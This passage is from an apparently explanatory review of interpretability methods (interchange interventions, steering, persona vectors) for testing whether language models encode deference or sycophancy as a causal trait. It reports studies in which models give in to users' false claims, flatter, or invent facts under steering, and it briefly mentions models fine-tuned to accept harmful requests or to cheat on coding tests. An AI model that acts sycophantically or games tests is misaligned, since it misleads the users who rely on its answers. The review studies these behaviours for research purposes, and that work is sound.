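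DAS could separate them. For each task, the researchers drew 4,096 pairs of questions that Llama answers correctly, trained DAS on 3,584 and held out 512. They chose the training settings once, on the weekday task, and then ran DAS at all 32 layers, before and after the part of each layer that processes every position separately. They tried subspaces of 1 to 8 dimensions, or up to 16 where 8 were not enough.

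Just before that part of layer 18, held-out IIA was 93.4% for the starting month and 97.5% for the offset. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and IIA for the resulting month was 85.2%. For weekdays, the three scores were all above 98%. This is good evidence that Llama combines the two inputs at this point, although the scores may be slightly high because the researchers used held-out IIA to choose the number of dimensions. The evidence also covers only the questions Llama gets right, which for months is 65% of those asked.

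But the subspace for the resulting month apparently held an ordinary sum rather than a month. The researchers took the state from "six months after August" and copied it into addition problems, using the output subspaces for months and addition together. If the state meant February, Llama might have answered with a month or with 2. It tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus 8, because August is the eighth month. Across such swaps, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Llama apparently adds ordinary numbers at layer 18 and converts the sum into a month later. The researchers needed a different kind of prompt to tell which one the subspace represents, because "the answer is February" and "the sum is 14" predict the same output after every swap between month questions.

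## How would a trait hypothesis be set up so that the test could refute it?

A hypothesis about deference, for example, can specify in advance what the model should answer after every swap. The design below is an illustration, and no published study appears to have run all of it on a character trait.

The high-level model has two variables. D is the assistant's deference, which is low or high, and C is the status of the user's claim, which is right or wrong. Every prompt starts with an opening that sets the assistant's character. Then come a question, an answer that the assistant has supposedly already given, and an objection from the user. In a prompt with a wrong claim, the assistant has named Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user insists on Sydney. In a prompt with a right claim, the assistant has named Sydney and the user corrects it to Canberra. The assistant can concede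 or keep its answer, and the rule is

Y = concede if C = right or D = high; otherwise keep

An assistant with low deference therefore changes its answer when the user's objection is correct and keeps it only when the objection is wrong.

### The sixteen pairs

Swapping D takes the level of deference from the source input s and leaves the claim in the base input b as it was. The counterfactual prediction is

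Ŷ(b, s) = concede if C(b) = right or D(s) = high; otherwise keep

Two levels of deference and two kinds of claim make four kinds of input. Each can be the base or the source, so there are 16 ordered pairs. The base and source inputs should ask different questions, so that the source offers no help with the base question. Bold type marks the predictions that differ from the assistant's ordinary answer to the base input:

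| Base input (ordinary answer) | Source: low, right | Source: low, wrong | Source: high, right | Source: high, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, right (concede) | concede | concede | concede | concede |
| Low, wrong (keep) | keep | keep | **concede** | **concede** |
| High, right (concede) | concede | concede | concede | concede |
| High, wrong (concede) | **keep** | **keep** | concede | concede |

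Only four swaps should change the answer. In all of them, the user in the base input is wrong and the two inputs differ in deference.

A swap that simply reversed whatever the assistant was about to do would pass all four of these pairs, so the test needs the other 12. In eight of them the user is right, so the assistant should concede whatever the source contains. A subspace for contrariness would fail here, because it would make the assistant reject a correct objection. In the remaining four pairs the user is wrong and both inputs have the same level of deference, so the swap should not change the answer. If the subspace encoded whether the claim is correct, a source with a correct claim would make a firm assistant concede.

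The prediction for these 12 pairs would also hold if the swap had no effect. The researcher should therefore draw the other four pairs more often, so that the predicted answer changes in about half of the tests, as Sasaki and colleagues did in their comparisons of quantities.

One pair works like the sum of 14 in the adder. The base is a deferential assistant facing a wrong claim, and the source is a firm assistant facing a right one. Without the swap, both concede, the first because it is deferential and the second because the claim is right. After the swap, the assistant should be firm and the claim still wrong, so it should keep its answer. This is the only pair in the table whose predicted answer differs from the ordinary answers to both inputs.

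In some pairs, the source is a deferential assistant facing a correct claim. These pairs test whether the network represents deference even when it doesn't affect behavior, since the source assistant would have conceded anyway. If deference is a trait, D should still be high in the source, and copying it into a firm assistant should make that assistant give in to a wrong claim. If the network instead computes only whether it is about to give in to a false claim, the swap would change nothing, because the source assistant is responding to a correct one.

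A site in the later layers may represent whether the assistant is giving in to a falsehood, rather than how deferential it is. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones, using only questions whose answers the model knew. For each behaviour, they computed a direction by taking the average difference in activations between examples with and without it. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25.

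### Moving a letter instead of a trait

Suppose the assistant answers with a letter, and "A" always means that it concedes. Copying the state of a deferential assistant into a firm one might then make the firm one concede only because the copied state included the letter "A".

Reversing the options in half of the prompts helps distinguish a transfer of deference from a transfer of the answer letter. For example, "A" could mean concede in the base input and keep the original position in the source input, with "B" meaning the opposite in each. Both inputs present a wrong claim. The firm assistant in the base input ordinarily answers "B" to keep its position, and the deferential assistant in the source input answers "B" to concede. If the swap transfers deference, the base answer should change to "A", but if it transfers only the letter, the answer will stay "B". Using both option orders in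 the base and source inputs turns the 16 pairs into 64 combinations.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a similar device for multiple-choice questions. Its high-level model has one variable for the position of the correct option and another for the letter at that position. When the base and source inputs differ in both, swapping in the source's position should make the language model output the letter that the base input has at that position, while swapping in the source's letter should make it output that letter regardless of its position.

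Reversing the options cannot rule out that the swap transfers the decision to concede, whichever letter represents it. To rule that out, the researcher needs the pair in which a firm assistant facing a wrong claim (the base) receives the state of a firm assistant facing a right one (the source). If the trait hypothesis is right, the base assistant should not concede, even though the source assistant does.

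### Rival causal models

Passing all 64 combinations would show that something in the subspace acts like D in disputes about facts. That would not be enough to show that it is a trait, because a trait influences many behaviours. At least three other explanations would also account for the result. Two of them, a separate disposition for each behaviour and a record of the opening's words, appeared earlier in the networks that behaved alike in the three Sydney tests.

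The third rival hypothesis is general updating. The network computes U = u(p) from the opening p, where U is the weight it gives to any assertion, whoever makes it. Its response in behaviour i is k_i(U, q_i), where q_i is the rest of the prompt. U therefore affects the response only when the prompt contains an assertion.

This model follows a proposal by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. They added false claims to factual questions and varied who made the claims. Four recent commercial models adopted the false answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. It made little difference whether the reply would be seen by the user or only by a private grader. Shapira and colleagues conclude that giving in to a user's false belief is largely a failure of a useful process, revising answers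 in light of new information.

They also set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two smaller models, choosing the weights using only examples of giving in to users. The models then also revised their answers less often when a reliable source corrected them. This is good evidence that the two behaviors share some machinery, though the intervention changed weights rather than a value in the activations. An unsupported claim still had a somewhat larger effect on the models when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so they may defer to users in addition to having a general tendency to revise their answers.

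The trait-variable model and its three rivals differ in what a subspace learned on factual disputes should do elsewhere:

| Where the researcher applies the learned swap | Trait variable | Separate dispositions | Record of the words | General updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New factual disputes, familiar openings | works | works | works | works |
| Factual disputes, with source openings that call for deference in unfamiliar terms | works | works | fails | works |
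| Going along with a user's poor plan, familiar openings | works | fails | works | fails |
| A false claim from a textbook, with no user opinion | no effect | no effect | same effect as the source's opening itself | more or less acceptance |

The most common held-out test uses new factual disputes, which don't distinguish between the models. A swap that combines unfamiliar openings with a new behaviour should work only if there is a trait variable. The test should also include the textbook case, because a trait of deference to users should have no effect there.

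To apply the table, the researcher needs openings that share no words signaling the trait. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, took this precaution with the user's opinion. They had the user describe hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element instead of naming it. A program checked each description for content words shared with the answer, and another model rewrote any description that had them. For deference, one opening might tell the assistant to go along with the user, while another describes a junior clerk who has never contradicted a customer.

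Sycophancy might also be a combination of more basic traits, as *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes. Deference might then depend on, say, warmth and lack of confidence, and swapping either alone would shift only some of the behaviours. Or the subspace might carry a willingness to say false things. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the attention heads that matter for sycophancy overlap with those that matter for lying, even when the two sets of prompts have no content in common. A useful control is therefore a prompt that contains no user opinion and tells the assistant to lie.

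### Applying one subspace to other behaviours

If a single level of deference affects every behaviour, the directions that encode it in factual disputes must also encode it in the other behaviours. The researcher therefore learns the subspace on one family of behaviours and applies it unchanged to the rest. If the researcher learned a new subspace for each family, separate dispositions would pass the test as easily as a shared trait.

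*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) reports a test of this form on grammar. In "I wonder what the lion ate" and "It was the gazelle that the lion ate", the object of "ate" comes before the verb and leaves a gap after it. Many linguists think such constructions share an underlying structure. Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a single direction from one of seven constructions, or from all but one, and then applied it to the others in language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

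The test needed controls because a direction might transfer for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance in the sentence but leaves no gap. The other contrasted verbs that take an object with verbs that do not, so the model chose between the same next words as in the real test. In single-clause sentences, the learned directions had significantly larger effects on the constructions left out of training than on either control, at every position tested. Transfer was noticeably weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses, and the mechanism did not seem to carry over from one clause to another.

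For deference, the families might be factual disputes, doubts without a counterclaim ("Are you sure?"), poor plans, requests for feedback on weak work, and questionnaire items. Each needs its own version of C, such as whether the plan is sound or the work is good, and its own rule for how D and C determine the response. The researcher then learns the subspace on four families and tests it on the fifth, holding out each family in turn. One control could keep the options "concede" and "keep" but have a rule in the prompt determine which is chosen. Another could vary the assistant's formality in the opening instead of its deference.

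The families should also differ in what a deferential assistant says. If deference always means "yes", a direction that makes "yes" more likely will transfer perfectly. Some users should say they are sure something isn't true, so that "no" is the deferential answer.

Behaviours that look alike can depend on different parts of a network. Chen and colleagues ranked the early attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how much patching each one restored the correct answer after the user had stated a wrong opinion. Eight of the top ten heads were the same when the opinion came in a later turn, and eight were the same when the user described the answer instead of naming it. Only four were the same when the user asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to this kind of doubt carried the original correct answer and apparently suppressed it. A researcher who had tested only different ways of stating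 an opinion would have found mostly the same heads each time and might have concluded that the mechanism was general.

### Where differences in the trait come from

Chen and colleagues compared prompts with and without a stated user opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes similar swaps in both directions, which suppressed or induced agreement with the user. These swaps move information about what the user thinks, so they change the situation and not the trait. A swap can move deference only if the base and source inputs differ in how deferential the assistant is, even when the users say the same thing.

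Persona instructions are the easiest way to produce such a difference. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a study of internal patterns associated with traits, used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The pattern for sycophancy was active before the response began and predicted how sycophantic the response would be. A trait variable should be decodable at that point.

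Persona instructions don't work equally well on every model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models. The choice of persona clearly affected sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but had much less effect in others, such as GPT-OSS 20B. If the instruction doesn't change a model's behaviour, a swap has no difference to transfer.

A prompt can also convey a character without describing it. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and asked them to complete others as the same person. The larger models reproduced, and exaggerated, the correlations between scales found in the students. Probes could partly recover the students' scores on the other scales from the activations, though Hsu and colleagues stress that this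 doesn't show the measured directions produce the answers. Such a prompt would still be a good source input for testing whether the proposed trait variable is only a record of the prompt's words, because it need not contain an instruction to defer.

Conversation history can also set the level of deference. After a neutral opening, the assistant could give in to the user twice in one conversation and hold its ground twice in another. Swapping between these conversations tests whether the network infers a level of deference from the assistant's conduct and stores it in the same place as a level set by an instruction. The earlier turns should concern a different topic from the test question, such as where to eat, because otherwise the network could succeed by repeating its last response.

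The difference can also come from training. The researcher fine-tunes a copy of the network to be more deferential, runs the original and the copy on the same prompt, and moves part of the state from one to the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary activation patching because the input stays fixed and the networks differ.

Since both copies read the same words, a record of the opening cannot explain the result. The drawback is that the translation from states to levels of deference came from the original network, which may never produce some of the fine-tuned copy's states. The experiment also tests a somewhat different claim, that training changed the value of a variable both copies represent in the same way.

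Some evidence suggests that a small subspace can carry what a network has learned in fine-tuning. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers recovered about 91% to 94% of a fine-tuned copy's performance by replacing the original model's values along 16 directions at one layer with the copy's values. They chose the directions from the differences between the two models' states, and the result concerns a skill rather than a trait.

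### A portrayed character or the default assistant?

A model told to play a timid clerk may work out what such a clerk would say without becoming more deferential in general. Swapping activations between runs with different persona instructions might therefore find a variable for the character in the current text, while the model's deference when no instruction sets a character could depend on something else.

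Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that models have a default persona that also influences the characters they adopt in particular contexts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B without a system prompt to accept harmful requests. When a system prompt then told the model to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. A model's behavior under an instruction can therefore depend on both the instruction and the default persona, so the high-level causal model may need a variable for each.

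Zhao and colleagues also looked for the two influences at different token positions. They trained models to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests, each time under a particular system prompt. They then replaced a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model, either in the system prompt or in the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. The behaviour depended more on the system prompt's positions when it had stayed tied to its training prompt, and more on the start of the assistant's turn when it had spread to other prompts. They suggest that the system prompt's positions carry the influence of the particular character, and that the start of the assistant's turn carries that of the default persona. The evidence is a correlation across trained models, and they swapped whole states, so it indicates which positions to investigate but doesn't identify what the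 activations there represent.

For deference, the researcher could learn a subspace from persona instructions, then swap the part of the state in that subspace between the original network and a copy fine-tuned to be deferential, with no persona in the prompt. If the same variable controls deference in both portrayed characters and the default assistant, the swap should make the original more deferential and the copy less so. If there are two separate variables, the subspace should contain little of what fine-tuning changed. The researcher should first patch whole states between the two networks, because a subspace cannot transfer a difference that the full state doesn't contain.

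A story can test whether a subspace encodes the next speaker's deference or only the assistant's own. Suppose the base input asks a firm assistant to continue a story in which a customer tells an equally firm clerk that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In the source input, a deferential assistant answers a user directly. If the subspace encodes the next speaker's deference, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the clerk agree with the customer. The clerk should still disagree if it encodes only the assistant's.

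### Checking the behaviour before any swap

The researcher should first check that the network behaves as the high-level model predicts, and only then test whether it does so for the stated reason. For each question, this means running all four kinds of input and confirming that the assistant keeps its answer only when it is firm and the user is wrong. The assistant must also know the correct answer, since one that believes Sydney is Australia's capital shows no deference by agreeing with a user who says so.

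Chen and colleagues put each question through four checks of this sort. The model had to answer correctly when the user gave no opinion. It had to still choose the correct answer when two options swapped letters, and again when they swapped texts. At least one wrong opinion from the user also had to make the model prefer the wrong option. The swaps exclude questions on which the model merely favours a particular letter. *MIB* likewise keeps only examples that the model gets right on both the base and the source input.

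Such filtering limits the conclusion to questions on which the assistant is both knowledgeable and open to persuasion, so the researcher should report what share of questions pass. If only a tenth pass, the high-level model describes a small part of the assistant's behaviour even if every swap succeeds. The researcher must also fix the filter before seeing any swap results, because a filter chosen afterwards could remove the counterexamples.

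### Degrees of deference

Real assistants rarely concede every time or not at all, and deference presumably has more than two levels. The high-level model can therefore predict a probability of conceding for each level, based on ordinary runs without an intervention. If assistants with a moderately deferential opening give in to wrong claims 50% of the time, copying that level of deference into a firm assistant should produce a rate of about 50% on comparable questions.

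Log odds are useful here because they can register a change that is too small to alter the answer. Chen and colleagues express the effect of a swap as a fraction of the difference between two ordinary runs. Applied to deference, their measure is

effect = (L_swap − L_base) / (L_source − L_base)

The effect of the swap is (L_swap − L_base) / (L_source − L_base), where L_base is the log odds of conceding on the base input, L_swap is the log odds after the swap, and L_source is the log odds when the same question follows the source's opening. Suppose a firm assistant has log odds of −2, or a 12% chance of conceding, and a highly deferential one has log odds of 2, or 88%. If the swap raises the firm assistant's log odds to 1, or 73%, the effect is 3/4. An effect of 0 means the swap didn't change the log odds, and 1 means it moved them all the way to L_source.

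With several levels, overshooting is also an error. If the source is only moderately deferential, with log odds of 0, a swap that raises the firm assistant to 1 has an effect of 1.5. Deference rises, as it should, but by more than the copied level implies. *MIB* scores one of its tasks similarly, by the mean squared error between the causal model's prediction and the network's output. A trait test with five graded openings could be scored the same way, and would be harder to pass than one that checks only whether deference went up.

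### Scoring open-ended answers

People rarely ask an assistant to choose between "concede" and "keep". An open-ended reply might thank the user, repeat the correct answer and then suggest that both views have merit. The researcher needs a rule that maps such replies to values of Y, just as the alignment maps activations to values of D.

One solution is to write the start of the assistant's reply and look only at the next token. Chen and colleagues ended their prompts partway through a sentence stating the answer, so the next token had to name an option. For questions without options, they compared the first tokens of the correct answer and a plausible wrong one. This method gives an exact probability but covers only the start of a reply, which might later change direction.

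The alternative is to let the model write and have people or another model classify the result. Loos and Eberle (*KV-Cache Patching*, 2026) sampled 20 replies to each prompt when they moved states between fine-tuned and original models. They computed the uncertainty over prompts because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. They also checked for replies that collapsed into repetition. In one task, swaps in one direction caused this in 17% to 41% of replies.

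A scoring rule for deference needs a category for replies that neither concede nor keep the original answer. Otherwise, a swap that made the assistant incoherent might count as making it less deferential. The scorer should not know which swap produced each reply, and should use the same rule for ordinary runs.

DAS needs a loss that changes smoothly with the subspace, and a judge's verdict on a finished reply doesn't change smoothly. The simplest approach is to learn the subspace from single-token answers and test it on open-ended ones, which also checks that the subspace isn't specific to the multiple-choice format.

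### One token position or all of them

By the time the network reaches the user's objection, attention may have copied the level of deference from the opening to many later positions. Replacing it at one position would leave the old level at the others, where the network could still use it.

Loos and Eberle took the vectors that a transformer stores for attention to use later and swapped them between an original model and copies fine-tuned for 12 different behaviours, one of which was agreeing with users' claims about geography. Dispositions such as sycophancy transferred substantially, but only when the swap covered enough token positions. Adding the last token of the prompt to a swap that already covered the rest often made a large difference. Sycophancy tended to transfer most when the swap also covered the tokens of the reply as the model wrote it.

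Swapping every position carries over the words of the source prompt along with any trait, and it requires a way to match positions when two openings differ in length. In the multilingual study, Boguraev and colleagues pooled the states of several tokens when a part of the sentence was longer than one token. In a test of deference, it is easier to begin with the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. They are the same in every prompt, they come after the opening and the objection, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that they matter for default behavior. If swaps there have no effect, the researcher can widen the site to include the user's turn and then the opening, using the same 64 combinations each time.

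## What have interventions on traits and similar dispositions found?

A limited search found no studies that apply DAS to a personality trait, sycophancy or a persona. It found swap experiments on sycophancy and personas, but none that scored the swaps against a causal model with a trait variable. Such a study may still exist. Most of the nearest evidence comes from steering. The closest studies using learned swaps examine the sentiment of a text and a model's reliance on its context.

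### How steering differs from an interchange

Let v be a direction of length one that supposedly encodes deference, and let h(b) and h(s) be the states on the base and source inputs. The two interventions are

steering: h_new = h(b) + αv

interchange: h_new = h(b) + v vᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

The interchange is the DAS swap for a single direction, and α is the strength that the researcher chooses for steering.

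Suppose the value along v is about −2 when the assistant is firm and 2 when it is deferential. Copying the value from a deferential run into a firm one raises the firm run's value by 4, to 2. Copying it between two equally deferential runs leaves the value unchanged, and the causal model predicts no change in behaviour. Steering with α = 4 also raises the firm run's value to 2, but it raises the deferential run's value to 6, which the network may never produce by itself. With α = 20, the firm run ends at 18. A causal model with two levels of deference makes no prediction for a value of 18, so the researcher can only check whether deferential behaviour increased.

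Researchers often choose α by its results. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), which steers models on the Big Five traits, searches between 0 and 10 for the strength that gives the best score. The method reached a composite score of 4.41, where lower is better, compared with 7.45 and 7.62 for two methods that train the model. This search is a sensible way to produce a desired personality, but it is a weak test of a trait variable because the hypothesis can no longer fail by overshooting. The search would select the best-scoring strength even if it were three times the difference between the network's own high and low states.

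### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors are the best-known example of steering on traits. An automated pipeline takes a trait's name and description and generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours. The vector is the difference between the activations during responses that show the trait and during responses that do not. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination made the models produce unethical suggestions, flattery and invented facts, respectively. Anthropic also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

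The training experiments are more informative about whether these vectors correspond to anything the network uses. The researchers fine-tuned models on data that induced unwanted traits. One dataset, made up of wrong answers to maths problems, caused a model to express all three main traits. Subtracting a trait's vector after training reduced the trait, but it could also lower the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training largely prevented the model from acquiring the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU. Anthropic explains that the added vector supplies the change that training would otherwise produce, so the weights don't have to shift in that direction.

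The vectors also helped predict which training data would shift a trait. Training models on samples that strongly activated the sycophancy vector, drawn from a large collection of real conversations, made them more sycophantic, even when the researchers had first removed samples that openly displayed the trait. A direction found by prompting a model to play a character therefore has some connection to the character a model acquires in training. In the deference design, swaps between a network and its fine-tuned copy would test the same connection.

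The persona vector experiments lack a rule for when a trait should make no difference. For example, deference should make no difference when the user is right. The drops in MMLU scores suggest that subtracting a vector changes more than the trait.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measures steering by how much it closes the gap between a model's behaviour in its sycophantic and non-sycophantic conditions. On 300 held-out questions, an intervention along one direction at all prompt positions in layer 15 closed 54.5% of the gap. Another, along a different direction in layer 20 while the model wrote its response, closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%. The combined effect is nearly the sum of the separate ones, so neither direction seems to be a copy of the other. The paper notes that the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, because the interventions also differ in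 layer, direction and method.

The same paper traced how the network computes the values along these directions. It needed 16,451 connections between parts of the network to reconstruct the prompt value with at least 85% faithfulness, and 14,656 connections were not enough to reach that threshold for the response value. Even if a single number carries sycophancy at some layer, a very large part of the network may contribute to it.

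### Trait directions and human correlations

Hsu and colleagues asked whether the directions for different traits relate to one another as the traits do in people. They used 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of seven sizes. The 272 students' questionnaires contain 16 subscales, such as extraversion, loneliness and life satisfaction.

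To find the direction for a subscale, the researchers gave the model a full set of questionnaire answers in its system prompt. They set the items of that subscale to their maximum or minimum and randomised the rest. The direction for subscale k is

d_k = h̄_k(high) − h̄_k(low)

where the two terms are mean activations over 10 random sets of other answers and 20 open-ended questions. The 16 directions give 120 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the cosine similarity of the two directions with the correlation between the two subscales among the students.

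These two sets of numbers correlated at 0.66 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model, 0.42 in the 7-billion one and 0.37 in the 8-billion Llama one. The correlation was never above 0.14 in the seven base models. Controlling for the similarity of the items' text lowered it by less than 0.03 in every model, so similar wording does not explain the match. The choice of layer had a larger effect, with the highest correlation falling from 0.66 to 0.51 when the layer was fixed at about 60% of each network's depth.

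This geometry does not seem necessary for the behaviour. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model also exaggerated the human correlations in its answers by 28%, although its geometry score was only 0.13. Either base models produce the pattern in another way, or this method of finding directions misses what they use. Even a perfect match would not show that the model uses these directions to answer.

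Steering is closer to a causal test. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama instruct model, Hsu and colleagues fitted a new direction for each subscale by regression on the activations from the students' prompts. They added each direction in turn while the model answered the questionnaires and recorded how the answers on all 16 subscales changed. They then subtracted the average effect of each direction and the average responsiveness of each subscale, because a direction that raises every answer is not evidence about a particular trait.

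The remaining effects correlated with the human pattern at 0.28 (p = 0.009). In a separate run using nine of the directions from the high and low prompts, the kind whose geometry had matched the human data, the correlation was only 0.14 (p = 0.216). Across the models, the strongest specific effects came from two instruct models with 3 billion parameters, which had shown almost no human-like geometry. It is therefore unclear whether the directions that look most like human traits are the ones that affect answers in a trait-like way. Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory and say it does not show that these directions mediate the model's answers.

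This steering study comes closest of any to the deference design, because its prompts contain no instruction to show a trait and it measures the effects on many questionnaires. To add the swaps it still needs, a researcher could take two students whose answers on other scales suggest different levels of loneliness, and copy the value along the loneliness direction from the first student's run into the second's. The second run's answers about loneliness should then match the first student's, while its answers on unrelated scales should stay the same.

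### Swaps that change sycophancy

Several studies of sycophancy use interchange interventions. Chen and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same question with and without a wrong opinion from the user, then copied the last token's state from the run without the opinion into the run with it. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. In a control, neither prompt contained an opinion and the two differed only in which letters labelled the answers. There, the swap had no effect before layer 17. The user's opinion thus reaches the last token several layers before the model selects an answer.

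*When Truth Is Overridden* swaps whole states at a single late layer. When the state from a run without an opinion replaced the state from a run with one, Llama's sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47%. The swaps confirm that the late state affects the answer, but by that layer the state may already contain the answer, in which case swapping the whole state would transfer the answer too.

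Silencing attention heads can lower or raise sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues silenced a small set of early heads that carry the user's opinion in Llama, most of the sycophancy disappeared and accuracy hardly changed. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that silencing a different set of heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. The paper concludes that these heads control deference and not knowledge.

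The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The paper also describes the heads as carrying a signal that a statement is wrong, and an assistant that couldn't use this signal in a dispute would give in more often without being any more deferential. In the deference model, it would be treating a wrong claim as right, so C would change and D would not. Chen and colleagues likewise think these heads probably reflect truthfulness, because the method selected them by contrasting correct opinions with incorrect ones.

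A comparison of two Llama models supports this distinction. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B start from the same base weights but differ in their later training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* reports that the older model agreed sycophantically 39% of the time and the newer one 3.5%. Yet the overlap between the 72 most important heads for sycophancy and the 72 most important for lying fell only from 57 heads to 51. The later training reduced deference but left most of this overlap in place, so the level of deference presumably depends on something else, such as how later layers use the signal.

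The paper also examined agreement on contested opinions, where there is no correct answer. In five models, this agreement involved many of the same attention heads as agreement with factual errors, but its direction was nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis that fact and taste involve separate dispositions, because the directions may encode what the model is judging rather than how willing it is to give way.

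None of the swaps in these experiments took its source from a more deferential assistant that was facing the same user.

### Replacing one persona with another

Swaps between personas do vary the assistant, as in Loos and Eberle's study of 12 fine-tuned behaviours, described earlier. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) also swapped personas, exchanging the stored attention vectors of two of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The base persona was Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency-room veteran, and the source was Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding course. Both answered a user whose sourdough starter had died.

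The researchers counted expressions typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and her own name, in ten replies for each type of swap. Swapping the vectors in layers 9 to 20 produced 15.5 of these expressions per 100 words, and the vocabulary stayed fairly varied. Swapping them in layers 1 to 8 produced almost none. Swapping them in every layer raised the count to 24.8 but made the replies repetitive, and swapping them in layers 21 to 31 made the replies even more repetitive.

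They also tried partial swaps in the middle layers. Moving the vectors a quarter of the way towards Priya's gave 0.6 expressions per 100 words, and moving them halfway gave 3.2, about a fifth of the full effect. Even when a trait has degrees, a state halfway between two personas need not produce behaviour halfway between theirs, which is a reason to take intermediate levels of the trait from source inputs that call for them.

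The count is an imperfect measure of persona because the source vectors came from a run in which Priya had already begun her reply, so the swap could transfer her words and hesitations. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both personas processed the same reply. The middle-layer swap still moved the internal state at layer 28 towards Priya's almost as far as before, so transferred words cannot be the whole explanation. But a reply that breaks down into "um" and "oh, oh, oh" also looks more like Priya, and the researchers do not claim to have controlled persona behaviour.

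Their standard for such a claim resembles the deference design. It requires at least two behaviours that share no wording or format to change together under the intervention, with a scoring rule fixed in advance. Sun and colleagues tried to build a fluent and distinctive persona for this purpose, but simple features such as length were still enough to tell the contrasting texts apart. They stopped before asking anyone to label the replies. A test of deference could easily have the same problem, since deferential replies may be longer or contain more apologies.

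### A learned direction for sentiment

Sentiment resembles a trait in that it comes in degrees and can affect many outputs, though it is not a trait of the assistant. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used DAS and four simpler methods to look for a single direction that represents sentiment. They learned the directions from the adjectives in short artificial reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", where both words were positive or both were negative.

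To test a direction, they swapped the value along it between reviews with opposite sentiments. They measured the change in the logit difference, which is the model's preference for a positive over a negative continuation, and the share of swaps that reversed the preference. They used new adjectives for the artificial reviews and then turned to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real one-sentence film reviews. There they built 460 pairs from phrases that the model, Pythia-1.4b, classified correctly. The best results across layers were:

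| Direction | Artificial reviews: logit change | Artificial reviews: reversed | Treebank: logit change | Treebank: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Difference between means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Intervening on a direction learned from a few dozen adjectives reversed more than half of the model's judgements on real reviews, while intervening on a random direction had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses something like a general sentiment value. Directions found by DAS also transferred better than those found by taking the difference between means, the method behind persona vectors. Adding dimensions made transfer worse, probably because they fitted peculiarities of the artificial reviews.

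If 100% stands for the effect of patching the whole state, as the scale suggests, then 109.8% means that the learned direction had a larger effect than the complete state its value came from, so the swap may have done more than transfer sentiment. Tigges and colleagues got a more modest result in GPT-2 small when they swapped the outputs of the attention heads involved in the task at the adjective and verb. Swapping them only along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3% of the predictions, compared with 97% along all directions.

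The same study used steering as a further check. Adding larger negative multiples of the direction made continuations of a positive review steadily more negative. The researchers were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, but they trusted this result partly because the swaps had given consistent results.

They also found that the network stores sentiment information at punctuation marks. In stories where one person loves parties and another hates them, swapping the states at two commas changed the logit difference by 37%, while swapping the phrases before the commas changed it by 38%. The network relied more on the punctuation when there was more irrelevant text between the preference and the question. After 22 tokens, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases themselves. The network might likewise store a level of deference at the full stop after the opening.

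The sentiment experiments meet two requirements of the deference design. The swapped value comes from a real input, and the researchers test a direction on material unlike its training data. But every pair in the main test has opposite sentiments, so the swap should always change the answer. The test has no pairs like the 12 in the deference design where the swap should have no effect, and no second variable like C that affects the answer together with sentiment.

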